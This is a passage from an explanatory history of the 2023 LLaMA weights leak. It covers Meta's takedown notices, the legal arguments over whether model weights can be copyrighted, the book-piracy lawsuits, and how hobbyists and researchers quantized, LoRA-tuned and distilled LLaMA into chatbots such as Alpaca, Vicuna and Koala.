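The size of the download shows that the leak contained all four models at full size. The paper lists models with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights, or 117.4 billion in total. Meta stored each weight in two bytes, so the four models should take up about 234.8 billion bytes. Presser reported 235,164,838,073 bytes, a difference of less than 0.2 percent, which is about what one would expect from rounding in the paper's figures. (He also gives the total as 219G, because many programs count a gigabyte as slightly more than a billion bytes.)

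Two checks gave stronger evidence than file size that the torrent was genuine. A torrent includes a digital fingerprint of every piece, so a downloader's software can reject anything that doesn't match. When Presser pointed a torrent program at the files he had downloaded through the signed link, it accepted them at once and began sharing them, which showed that the torrent held the same files Meta's servers were sending out. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with Meta's and found that they matched.

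Many of the first people to try the model were disappointed. When a user of the forum Hacker News asked it about the meaning of life, its answer drifted into "I'm not really a party girl". People were disappointed partly because they expected a chatbot, but LLaMA was a base model, so they had to write the beginning of an answer themselves and let it finish. Presser also blamed Meta's sample code, which picks each next token from the likely ones with an adjustable amount of randomness. He thought Meta's settings allowed too much randomness and did nothing to discourage repetition.

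On the night he set up the mirror, Presser wrote that LLaMA probably wasn't as good as OpenAI's models, and that the 30B version didn't seem to know who Captain Picard was. By 6 March, after changing the settings, he was calling it "something incredible", based on a couple of hours of mostly accurate text about Star Trek. His impressions are thin evidence of how good LLaMA was, and Meta's test results are a better guide. But they show that he set up the mirror before he knew whether the model was worth having.

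### Who leaked it

Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant and not a Meta employee, since the torrent contained the kind of link that Meta sent to applicants. He also assumed that Meta could identify the applicant by checking the link against a list of those it had issued. The identifying code was in the script that came with the model, although Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta had put it in the model itself to catch leakers. Di Ferrante's comparison found no difference in the weights, so they apparently carried no personal mark, and an applicant who had deleted the script before making the torrent would have been much harder to trace.

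Even if someone traced the link, they would learn only who had received it from Meta. Presser had shown that a stranger could use it, so the recipient might have posted the torrent or passed the link to a friend or colleague who did.

On 4 March someone published *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, which began "llamanon here" and gave step-by-step instructions for running the models on less memory. The writer used Linux, complained about some of the software that Meta recommended, agreed with Presser that Meta's sample code was poor, and asked readers to download all the weights and keep sharing them. The writer was probably the person who had made the original 4chan post, because the guide addressed regulars of the same thread, but anyone could have signed it with that person's nickname.

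Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. It has never announced that it found the leaker, and there is no public sign that it sued or otherwise punished anyone for the original post. It may have cut off an applicant or complained to a university without outsiders hearing about it.

### Meta keeps the gate

Meta first responded publicly on Monday, 6 March, neither confirming nor denying the leak. In the fullest version of the response, quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that Meta had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson added that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Reuters' *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (2023) interpreted this to mean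 that Meta would keep giving its models to approved researchers.

The word "tried" was an understatement, since the attempt had plainly succeeded. Vice called the leak the first time that a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public, and Fortune (2023) repeated this. The claim is true only of major companies, since intruders had stolen NovelAI's image generator five months earlier. Unlike NovelAI, Meta had sent its weights to outsiders itself and was relying on those recipients not to share them.

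Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and ended up "in the worst place of all". He said the model was still fairly closed to the general public, but anyone malicious who looked for it could get it. Universities and companies that wanted to be seen using LLaMA lawfully still had to apply and wait for files that anyone could download the same day.

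Still, it made some sense for Meta to continue with the policy, because closing the programme would not have recalled any copies and would have cut off the researchers who had kept to the rules. LeCun was still defending openness in May, when he said "The platform that will win will be the open one" in a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. He was talking about competition with Google and OpenAI more than about research. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk before releasing the model. In the letter, which appears in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, they faulted the way Meta had released LLaMA when there was a realistic prospect that it would spread widely even without the company's permission.

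By the time a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy, the company had started sending takedown notices to websites that hosted copies of the weights.

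## Who owns a file of weights? Takedowns and the law since March 2023

Meta asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA, and on 20 March 2023 it sent GitHub a takedown notice. Such a notice depends on the sender owning a copyright, and it was unclear whether anyone could own the copyright in a file of numbers that a computer had worked out by itself.

### One notice, 403 repositories

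The GitHub notice concerned llama-dl, Presser's program for downloading the weights. Meta (2023) sent it through a contractor, OpSec Online, and accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads of LLaMA. Only "facilitating" fitted, because Presser's project was a short script with a page of instructions, and the weights were in his Cloudflare storage. Removing the script therefore deleted no copy of the model. US law can hold people liable for helping others infringe a copyright, but only if the material is protected by copyright.

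Hundreds of GitHub users had "forked" this project, or copied it into their own accounts. According to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the site normally leaves forks up when it disables the original, because their owners may have changed them. It expects the complainant to check the forks and list any that infringe. When there are more than 100 repositories, the complainant can instead state that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that all or most of the forks infringe too. OpSec included that statement without saying how many it had reviewed, and GitHub disabled all 403 repositories.

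Presser had thought Meta would leave hobbyists alone. In his notes on llama-dl, he warned only that anyone who started charging for access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. He pointed out that the chip-maker Nvidia had released an image generator on similar noncommercial terms but never seemed to care enough to pursue Artbreeder, a service that used it anyway.

The procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A website that hosts other people's files is not liable for their infringements if it removes material when a copyright owner complains. Damages can reach $150,000 for a single claim, so websites have a strong reason to comply. GitHub checks that a complaint contains what the law requires and leaves the two sides to argue about whether it is right. OpSec declared under penalty of perjury that it could act for the owner of an exclusive right,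 but GitHub did not have to decide whether Meta had such a right in the weights.

A user who thinks a complaint is mistaken can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury, and must accept that the complainant may sue. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the complainant has gone to court. If nobody sues, the material returns without a judge considering who owns it.

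### Presser's four arguments

The counter-notice that Presser posted online, dated 31 March, is only a draft. It opens with an instruction to write a reply arguing that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. Meta's notice and the reply follow, with the sender's name and address left blank. The text looks very much like a request to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer.

The reply first argues that nobody can hold copyright in LLaMA's weights because the model was trained on publicly available data, most of it in the public domain. But most publicly available text on the web is still in copyright, and a work made from public-domain material can itself be copyrighted, as a new translation of Homer can.

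The next argument is that neural networks mainly learn facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. This helps Presser little, because copyright can still protect the way facts are expressed. An encyclopedia's publisher, for example, owns its wording. A court would have to decide whether the file of weights is somebody's expression, whatever facts went into it.

The draft also relies on the merger doctrine. When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, US courts refuse copyright in the expression, because owning it would amount to owning the idea. This argument works for a single weight, which can only be written as a number, but less well for the whole file. The Brown students' replication of GPT-2 had different weights but predicted most texts about as well as the original, so there are many ways to write a model that does the same job.

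The best of the four arguments is that weights are functional. US copyright law excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are numbers that a computer uses to carry out a calculation. But copyright covers computer programs, which are functional too. In 1983 a US appeals court held that it covers even object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs and people can hardly read. Presser needed to explain in the draft why weights are different, but didn't.

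He seems to have succeeded anyway. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, the user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. The summary does not quote the filing, so Presser may have sent something better than the draft. An automated software directory still linked to llama-dl by shawwn about three years after he created it, which supports the report that GitHub restored it.

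### A work without an author

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that Meta gave up on takedowns as LLaMA spread and people began to contest them. They also supply the argument that Presser's draft lacked. Object code still reflects something a person wrote, because a compiler translates it from source code that programmers write by hand, but no person writes a model's weights.

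This matters because US law grants copyright only to human authors. Four days before Meta's notice to GitHub, the US Copyright Office published guidance on works made with AI. It compared a prompt to instructions to a commissioned artist, because the user says what to make and the machine determines how to make it. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Developers choose the data and the method, which gives them a good deal of influence over the model's behavior, but the training process sets the individual weights.

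A photographer can own the copyright in a picture without placing each patch of light and dark on the film. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. Those were choices about what the picture would look like. Meta's engineers made many choices too, but they could not have predicted the 65 billion numbers that resulted and would struggle to explain what most of them do.

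A developer might instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. US law does protect an original selection of material, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available on the web is original enough. The claim would also be risky for the developer, because it would support authors who sue AI companies on the grounds that the models contain their books. In September 2023, Lemley's law firm announced that he was defending Meta in one such case (Lex Lumina, 2023). His view of weights undercuts Meta's takedown notices, but it is consistent with a defence that LLaMA is not a copy of anybody's books.

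Practising lawyers have reached the same conclusion. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, says that weights are unlikely to be copyrightable and that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in them. Henderson and Lemley argue by analogy from cases about software and AI-made pictures, so their conclusion is a well-supported prediction of what a court would do.

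Another possible protection for weights is the European Union's database right. Since 1996 the EU has given the makers of databases a 15-year right to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that this right could cover weights. But the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can retrieve individually, and a single weight means nothing to a human reader. The article replies that the EU's Court of Justice has read the definition broadly enough to include a topographical map, and that an item needs to be valuable only to somebody interested in it.

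The other, more serious difficulty is that the right rewards investment in collecting or presenting existing material, and the court has ruled that money spent on creating the material doesn't count. Training seems to create the weights. The article suggests that training merely organises information already in the data, but that is a very broad reading of "collecting". In any case, only people and companies based in the EU qualify. Meta's headquarters are in California, so it would have had trouble claiming the right even though some of LLaMA's developers worked in Paris.

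### Why leaking can still be unlawful

Copyright binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the owner. If nobody holds copyright in weights, a developer has to rely on laws that bind fewer people, though those laws may still apply to someone who leaks them.

An approved applicant who passed LLaMA on could face a claim for breaking Meta's licence. Someone who then downloaded it by torrent had not agreed to the licence, and as Henderson and Lemley point out, a contract binds only its parties. The noncommercial condition might be unenforceable even against people who had agreed to it. Federal copyright law can override a contract that recreates rights Congress chose not to grant, and US courts disagree about when it does. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts in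 breach of X's terms. He held that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over material it didn't own. Other courts enforce such terms more readily, and Henderson and Lemley expect them to uphold a noncommercial restriction.

Trade secret law is a better fit for weights that stay inside a company. According to Chambers, the information must be valuable because others don't generally know it, and the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Meta had sent LLaMA to many outsiders, using download links that worked for anyone, so a court might have doubted that its measures were reasonable. Once thousands of people have the files, the secret is permanently lost, though the person who disclosed it can still be liable. NovelAI would have had a stronger case, since intruders had taken its model from its own repositories.

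The US law against computer hacking has limits too. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use a computer system don't break this law merely by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose. That ruling probably protects an applicant who downloaded LLaMA with a valid link and then shared it, at least from a hacking charge. Presser's legal position was weaker because he knowingly used a link that Meta had issued to somebody else. Neither situation was tested in court.

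So a leaker may have broken a promise or betrayed a secret even though people who later copy the file infringe no copyright. The absence of copyright also doesn't show that leaking is morally right.

### The pirated books

According to a report quoted by Copyhype (2024), Presser built Books3, part of LLaMA's training text, in 2020 by scraping the library of the pirate site Bibliotik. Meta had therefore trained LLaMA on books that Presser copied without permission, and then accused him of infringing its copyright in the resulting model. In January 2024, Meta told a federal court that it had used "portions of Books3".

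The admission came in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by the comedian Sarah Silverman, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs claimed that Meta had infringed their copyright by copying their books for training, and that LLaMA was a "derivative work", an adaptation of the books. Complete Music Update's *Meta says AI training is fair use in response to author lawsuit* (2023) reports that Meta answered the first claim by arguing that training is fair use. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

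The judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed the second claim in November 2023. He called it "nonsensical" and saw no way to understand the models as a recasting of any of the books (quoted in Willison, 2023). This helped Meta against the authors but did not establish that Meta owned the weights. Someone would still have to show that the weights express something Meta's engineers wrote.

Many people accused Meta of a double standard. According to Plagiarism Today, Franklin Graves of IPWatchdog, a website on intellectual property law, noted the irony of using countless protected works without permission and then invoking copyright to protect the model. Meta's two positions can be consistent. It could argue that training turns books into something very different, while a person who posts the weights distributes an exact copy. That argument has some force, but only if copyright covers the weights. Henderson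 and Lemley add that companies that take data from everyone else make unsympathetic plaintiffs, and that a developer that persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly could face strict enforcement of other websites' terms.

The charge also applies to Presser, who had shown no more respect for the authors' rights than Meta had. As with NovelAI and the artists, the authors' grievance against Meta doesn't obviously entitle anyone else to the weights.

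Meta's conduct looked worse as the case went on. *Meta AI Used 'Astonishing' Load Of Pirated Works, Writers Say* (Konnath, 2025) describes internal messages that the court unsealed in February 2025. The writers suing Meta alleged that it had downloaded tens of millions of pirated works from peer-to-peer networks, like those that had spread LLaMA. One engineer had written that doing this "from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right".

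Even so, Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, finding that its use of the thirteen authors' works was fair. He reasoned that because the use was "highly transformative", the authors needed to win decisively on its effect on the market for their books, and they had not (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). The victory was narrow because it rested on the evidence these authors had presented. Chambers notes Chhabria's warnings that a transformative use isn't always fair and that a flood of AI-written work might damage the market for human writing.

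Another judge in the same court had ruled days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. Since then, according to Chambers, plaintiffs have focused on where companies got their copies.

The academic publisher Cognella (2026) followed this strategy in the complaint it filed against Meta on 4 May 2026. It accuses Meta of turning to "shadow libraries" of pirated books and articles instead of paying for licences. Cognella also alleges that Meta "fed from, and then back into" the illicit market, which suggests that the company supplied pirated material as well as taking it. These allegations concern Meta's right to use the books, so even a complete victory for Cognella would not decide whether Meta can stop people from copying its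 weights.

### The notice to Heretic

Meta was still sending legal notices in May 2026, when a firm acting for it wrote to Heretic, a free software project that publishes versions of open-weight models altered to refuse fewer requests. By then Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download, under licences that allowed limited modification, so this notice did not concern a leak.

Heretic took down its altered Llama models and issued a mock recantation. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* quotes from the statement, which the project's founder signed "p-e-w, Chief Heretic". He announced that the project was "recanting" the models and had removed them from every repository it controlled. He also mentioned the lawsuits over how Meta had made Llama, and professed to want AI to remain "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

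Meta's claim against Heretic was in one respect stronger than its claim against Presser, because people who download Llama from Meta accept a licence, which the company might be able to enforce as a contract. But Henderson and Lemley argue that such licences are weaker than they look. Developers of ordinary open-source software can stop anyone who breaks the terms from using their copyrighted code. If weights have no copyright, people don't need a copyright holder's permission to use them, and somebody who gets the file from a third party may have no contract with Meta either. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes the dispute as one about intellectual property, but Heretic complied, so Meta never had to prove that it owned any.

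To prepare for the next notice, the project copied its code to Codeberg, a hosting site in Germany, and announced that it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single company.

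## March to July 2023: what people built on the leaked weights

When Meta's contractor complained to GitHub on 20 March 2023, people had been running LLaMA on laptops for ten days, and researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions. The original files were awkward to use. The 7B model took up more than 13 gigabytes, the usual method of fine-tuning needed several times that much memory, and the model only continued text. Programmers shrank it by rounding its weights, reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by training only a small correction to the weights, and taught it to answer questions by imitating OpenAI's models.

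### Rounding the weights

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March. The program runs LLaMA on a computer's main processor, so it doesn't need a graphics card. Gerganov had earlier written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. He said his goal for llama.cpp was to run LLaMA "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook".

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Meta used 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 values, while 4 bits allow only 16. The first version of llama.cpp split the weights into blocks of 32. In each block it took the largest weight, ignoring minus signs, and divided it by 7 to get a scale for the block. It divided every weight in the block by that scale and rounded the result to a whole number between −7 and 7. If the largest weight is 0.35, the scale is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which the program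 stores as 2. To use the weight later, it multiplies 2 by 0.05 and gets 0.10.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) explains why programs round weights in blocks. If a whole matrix (a large table of weights) shared one scale, an unusually large weight would make the rounding too coarse for all the others. For example, if the largest weight were 3.5, the scale would be 0.5, and 0.12 would round to zero. When each block has its own scale, an outlier reduces the precision of only the 31 other weights in its block.

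The 32 weights in a block take up 16 bytes at 4 bits each, and the scale adds 4, so the block is 20 bytes instead of 64. The 7B model therefore shrinks from 13.48 gigabytes to about 4.2, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. It also runs faster, because the computer must read nearly all the weights from memory for every token it produces.

Simon Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop on the night of 10 March, and the 13B model, at just under 8 gigabytes, the next morning. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at about ten seconds per token. The next day Anish Thite got it working on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. The laptop version was fast enough to use, but the other two were too slow to be practical. The phone would have needed nearly an hour to write a hundred-word reply.

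Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, compared this to August 2022, when Stable Diffusion first let people run a good image generator at home. He thought its release had set off so much invention because developers "could mess around with the guts" of the model, and he expected the same with language models. He had been waiting for one that was easy to run, good enough to be useful and open enough to tinker with.

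The comparison with Stable Diffusion was accurate about the pace of what followed, but the legal position was different because Stable Diffusion's licence allowed commercial use and LLaMA's did not. Willison also worried about harms such as spam, romance scams and automated radicalization, now that no company controlled how people used the model.

In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, published on 13 March, Willison wrote that he had not seen a robust comparison of the 4-bit version with the original, so it was unclear how much the rounding had damaged the model.

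### Training a small correction

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model. For every weight it adjusts, the usual method also stores how the weight affected the latest error and two running averages from earlier steps. According to Dettmers and colleagues, fine-tuning the 65B model this way takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or about 12 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running it.

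Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had already described a way to avoid most of this cost. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices, and training changes only those two.

Many of the matrices in LLaMA 7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Their product corrects every weight in the full matrix, but together they contain only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W₀. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers requires training about 4.2 million numbers,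 or 0.06 percent of the model.

The method cannot produce every possible correction, because each row of BA is a mixture of the same eight rows of A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only changes of this restricted kind. Their experiments supported the guess, since LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, including GPT-3. B starts out filled with zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, a programmer can add BA to W₀, and the result runs as fast as the original.

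The correction is also much smaller than the full model. For GPT-3, it took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. Someone who fine-tuned LLaMA with LoRA could publish B and A without publishing any of Meta's weights.

### Alpaca learns from OpenAI's model

OpenAI had taught GPT-3 to follow instructions by having people write good answers to customers' requests and rank the model's attempts, which took a lot of labour. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced in *Alpaca* on 13 March that they had taught LLaMA 7B to follow instructions for less than $600.

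The Stanford team adapted Self-Instruct, a method other researchers had published in 2022, in which a language model writes most of its own training examples. It starts with 175 tasks that people wrote, each with a good answer. The team's program picked three of these at random and put them at the top of a numbered list of 20. Then text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, continued the list with new tasks and answers. The prompt, which Willison reproduced, asked for varied verbs and answers of under 100 words, and ruled out tasks that a language model can't do, such as waking the user at 5 pm. The program repeated this with different examples until it had 52,000 tasks, which cost just under $500 in OpenAI fees.

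Self-Instruct had used a model's output to improve that same model. The Stanford team instead used a strong model's output to train a weaker one, which is called distillation. They fine-tuned all of LLaMA's weights, without LoRA, on the 52,000 tasks and answers. This took three hours on eight data-centre chips, which would cost less than $100 to rent for that time.

The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The near tie surprised the students, who acknowledged that the test was limited. Five people judging their own project on fewer than 200 comparisons could easily miss a real difference. The students also found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city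 had lost that status in 1974.

The team restricted Alpaca to academic research because Meta's licence for LLaMA was noncommercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and they had not built adequate safety measures. They published the 52,000 examples and the code to generate them, and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the fine-tuned weights. They put a demonstration online but later took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters for harmful content.

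### Ten weeks of chatbots

Other groups reused or varied this recipe within days.

| Model | Published in 2023 | LLaMA version | Fine-tuned on | Reported cost | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | 7B | 52,000 tasks answered by text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | Blind comparison by five of its authors |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 14 March | 7B | Alpaca's examples | Five hours on one gaming card | A few answers set beside Alpaca's |
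| GPT4All | Late March | 7B | 437,605 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo | About $1,300, including failed runs | Perplexity on a set of reference answers |
| Vicuna | 30 March | 13B | 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT | About $300 | Scores from GPT-4 on 80 questions |
| Koala | 3 April | 13B | ChatGPT's answers and public datasets | Under $100 | Blind comparison by about 100 paid raters |
| Guanaco | May | 65B | About 9,000 examples from volunteers' conversations | 24 hours on one professional card | Scores from GPT-4 on Vicuna's questions |

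A programmer known as tloen started *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) the day Stanford announced Alpaca. By the next evening, tloen had used LoRA to train a similar model on a single RTX 4090, an expensive gaming card. Stanford had used eight data-centre chips. Tloen judged the model's answers comparable to Alpaca's, "though possibly with more minor mistakes", and published examples from both. When asked about the king of France in 2019, both models named Emmanuel Macron. The project had 17,803 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub by January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Instruct-tune LLaMA on consumer hardware*.

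In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues used many more examples. Between 20 and 26 March they collected about a million answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model OpenAI sold to programmers. Removing failed answers left 806,199. They then dropped a whole group of questions that had produced short, repetitive answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the rest with LoRA and released a 4-bit version for ordinary processors. The model did better than a copy of Alpaca-LoRA on their only test, but that test measured how well it predicted reference answers, which is weak evidence that its own answers were good.

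Vicuna's developers, a team from several universities, collected their data from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, so they didn't have to pay OpenAI for it. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its title, and a note for the asterisk called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March, compared Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions in pairs and gave each answer a mark out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693.

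That percentage overstates how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT. Untuned LLaMA 13B, which could barely hold a conversation, got 513 points out of 800. GPT-4 also scored Vicuna's answers differently depending on what it compared them with, giving them 704 points beside Alpaca's but 638 beside ChatGPT's. LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and programming.

The Berkeley team behind Koala used human raters, who found its answers at least as good as ChatGPT's in more than half of the comparisons (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023, *Koala*). A version trained only on ChatGPT's answers did slightly better than one trained on those answers plus twice as much other data. The difference might have been chance, but it suggested that copying a better model was enough. Geng and colleagues thought that collecting good examples might improve small models more than making them bigger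 would.

In May, Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined quantization with LoRA in a method they called QLoRA. They stored the original weights in 4 bits, converted each one back to 16 bits when a calculation needed it, and trained only the LoRA correction, which they kept at 16 bits. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune LLaMA 65B from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, so the job fitted on a single professional graphics card.

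QLoRA rounds weights more efficiently than the first llama.cpp did. Most of a model's weights are close to zero, so evenly spaced values waste some of the 16 available on sizes that rarely occur. QLoRA spaces its values more closely near zero and more widely at the extremes. It also rounds the scales. A 32-bit scale for each block of 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and rounding cuts this to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 gigabytes on the 65B model. Dettmers and colleagues found that models fine-tuned this way did as well as models fine-tuned at 16 bits.

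The largest chatbot in the QLoRA paper, Guanaco 65B, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's questions. But the paper warned that current chatbot benchmarks couldn't be trusted to measure accurately how good a chatbot was. It also included deliberately chosen examples in which Guanaco failed and ChatGPT did not.

### Who needed the leak?

Journalists and bloggers often credit the leak with all of these models. Rodriguez (2023), for example, opened *Meet Koala*, an article about the Berkeley chatbot, with what the leak had "sparked". But Koala came from a university, and Meta had invited academics, among others, to apply for the weights.

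The Stanford team did not say how it got LLaMA. It thanked Meta for releasing the models, kept to the noncommercial licence and asked before publishing its own weights, as an approved applicant would be expected to do. The developers of Koala, Vicuna and Guanaco did not say how they got their copies either, but they were also mostly at universities that Meta would have had little reason to refuse. The developers of GPT4All, who also gave no explanation, worked at a company, Nomic. Meta considered applications from industrial laboratories, so working there doesn't show that they used the leak. It would be wrong to list any of these models as a product of the leak without better evidence.

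The evidence is clearer for Alpaca-LoRA, whose program downloaded LLaMA from an unofficial copy that another user had put on Hugging Face. Anyone could therefore run it without applying to Meta. tloen's to-do list in the first version of *Alpaca-LoRA* ended with "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!" Gerganov's llama.cpp contained no weights, so its users had to find their own. Some had Meta's approval, but Willison's guide had pointed readers to both the torrent and the application form.

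Approved researchers could probably have built the best-known chatbots without the leak, but the chatbots would have had far fewer users. Without the original weights, hobbyists with gaming cards would have had no use for llama.cpp, LoRA adapters or Stanford's training examples until somebody released a comparable model. Hobbyists also tested these tools on all kinds of computers and improved them, though nobody has measured how much of the progress was due to them.

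### Publishing only the difference

University teams that wanted to share their fine-tuned LLaMA models could not simply post the weights, because that would have meant sharing most of LLaMA itself. The developers of Koala and Vicuna tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their weights and the original ones. If fine-tuning had changed a weight from 0.120 to 0.123, they published 0.003. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add the differences to the original weights and recover the chatbot, but the differences were useless on their own. *Koala 7b* reproduces the Berkeley team's instructions, in which the team cites LLaMA's licence as the reason for this method and tells users to obtain the original weights first.

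The method let Meta decide who could use the chatbots only as long as nobody but its approved applicants had LLaMA. By April, other people had it too. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue that grades models by how open they are, notes in its entry on Koala that leaked copies of LLaMA were "in wide circulation". Anyone with a leaked copy could combine it with the published difference to get the finished model, then share that model with everyone else.

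A user called TheBloke soon added Berkeley's weight differences to an unofficial copy of LLaMA 7B and listed the commands used on a Hugging Face page titled *Koala*. TheBloke posted the complete chatbot, including 4-bit versions ready for llama.cpp, and repeated Berkeley's notice that it was for academic research only. The page recorded 3,261 downloads in one month.

Nomic's 4-bit GPT4All ran without a separate copy of LLaMA, so the file had to contain Meta's weights, altered and rounded, rather than just the differences from them. Vicuna's developers switched from differences to complete weights when they released a new version on 22 June, although it was still based on the original LLaMA.

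### Copying ChatGPT's style

By May, many people in the tech industry thought that open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and a leaked Google memo cited projects like Vicuna as evidence that the big companies were losing their lead. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). All five people who wrote Koala's announcement also worked on the paper, so they were checking their own earlier conclusions.

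The paper "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes a series of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The models started from GPT-2 and from LLaMA 7B and 13B, and the amount of training text varied from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. The text came from ShareGPT and elsewhere that people had posted ChatGPT's answers. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

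Gudibande and colleagues then tested the models on questions with right and wrong answers, and imitation brought almost no improvement. Imitation made LLaMA worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

| Model | Before imitation | After imitating ChatGPT broadly | After imitating it on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

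(ChatGPT itself scored 31.)

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81 percent of the time. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of LLaMA's answers authoritative in tone before imitation training and 98 percent after. In one example, the imitator answered a technical question about machine learning with an introduction, a tidy list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject, or didn't have time to look it up, could easily prefer such an answer.

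Gudibande and colleagues argued that this happened because LLaMA had gained its knowledge from a trillion tokens or more, and a few million tokens of conversation could teach it how to present that knowledge but add little to it. Training it on facts it hadn't already learned might even teach it to guess. Starting from a larger model helped, while adding more imitation data barely did. They concluded that people who wanted better open models should work on the base models, which was nearly the opposite of what the Koala team had suggested in April.

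Imitation was still useful. It turned a program that continued text into one that did what users asked, and nobody had to hire people to write thousands of answers. The imitators also became less toxic, because they learned from ChatGPT's answers to decline offensive requests. Imitation could also teach a specific skill. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer examples like those in the test took LLaMA 13B more than halfway to ChatGPT's score (last column of the table).

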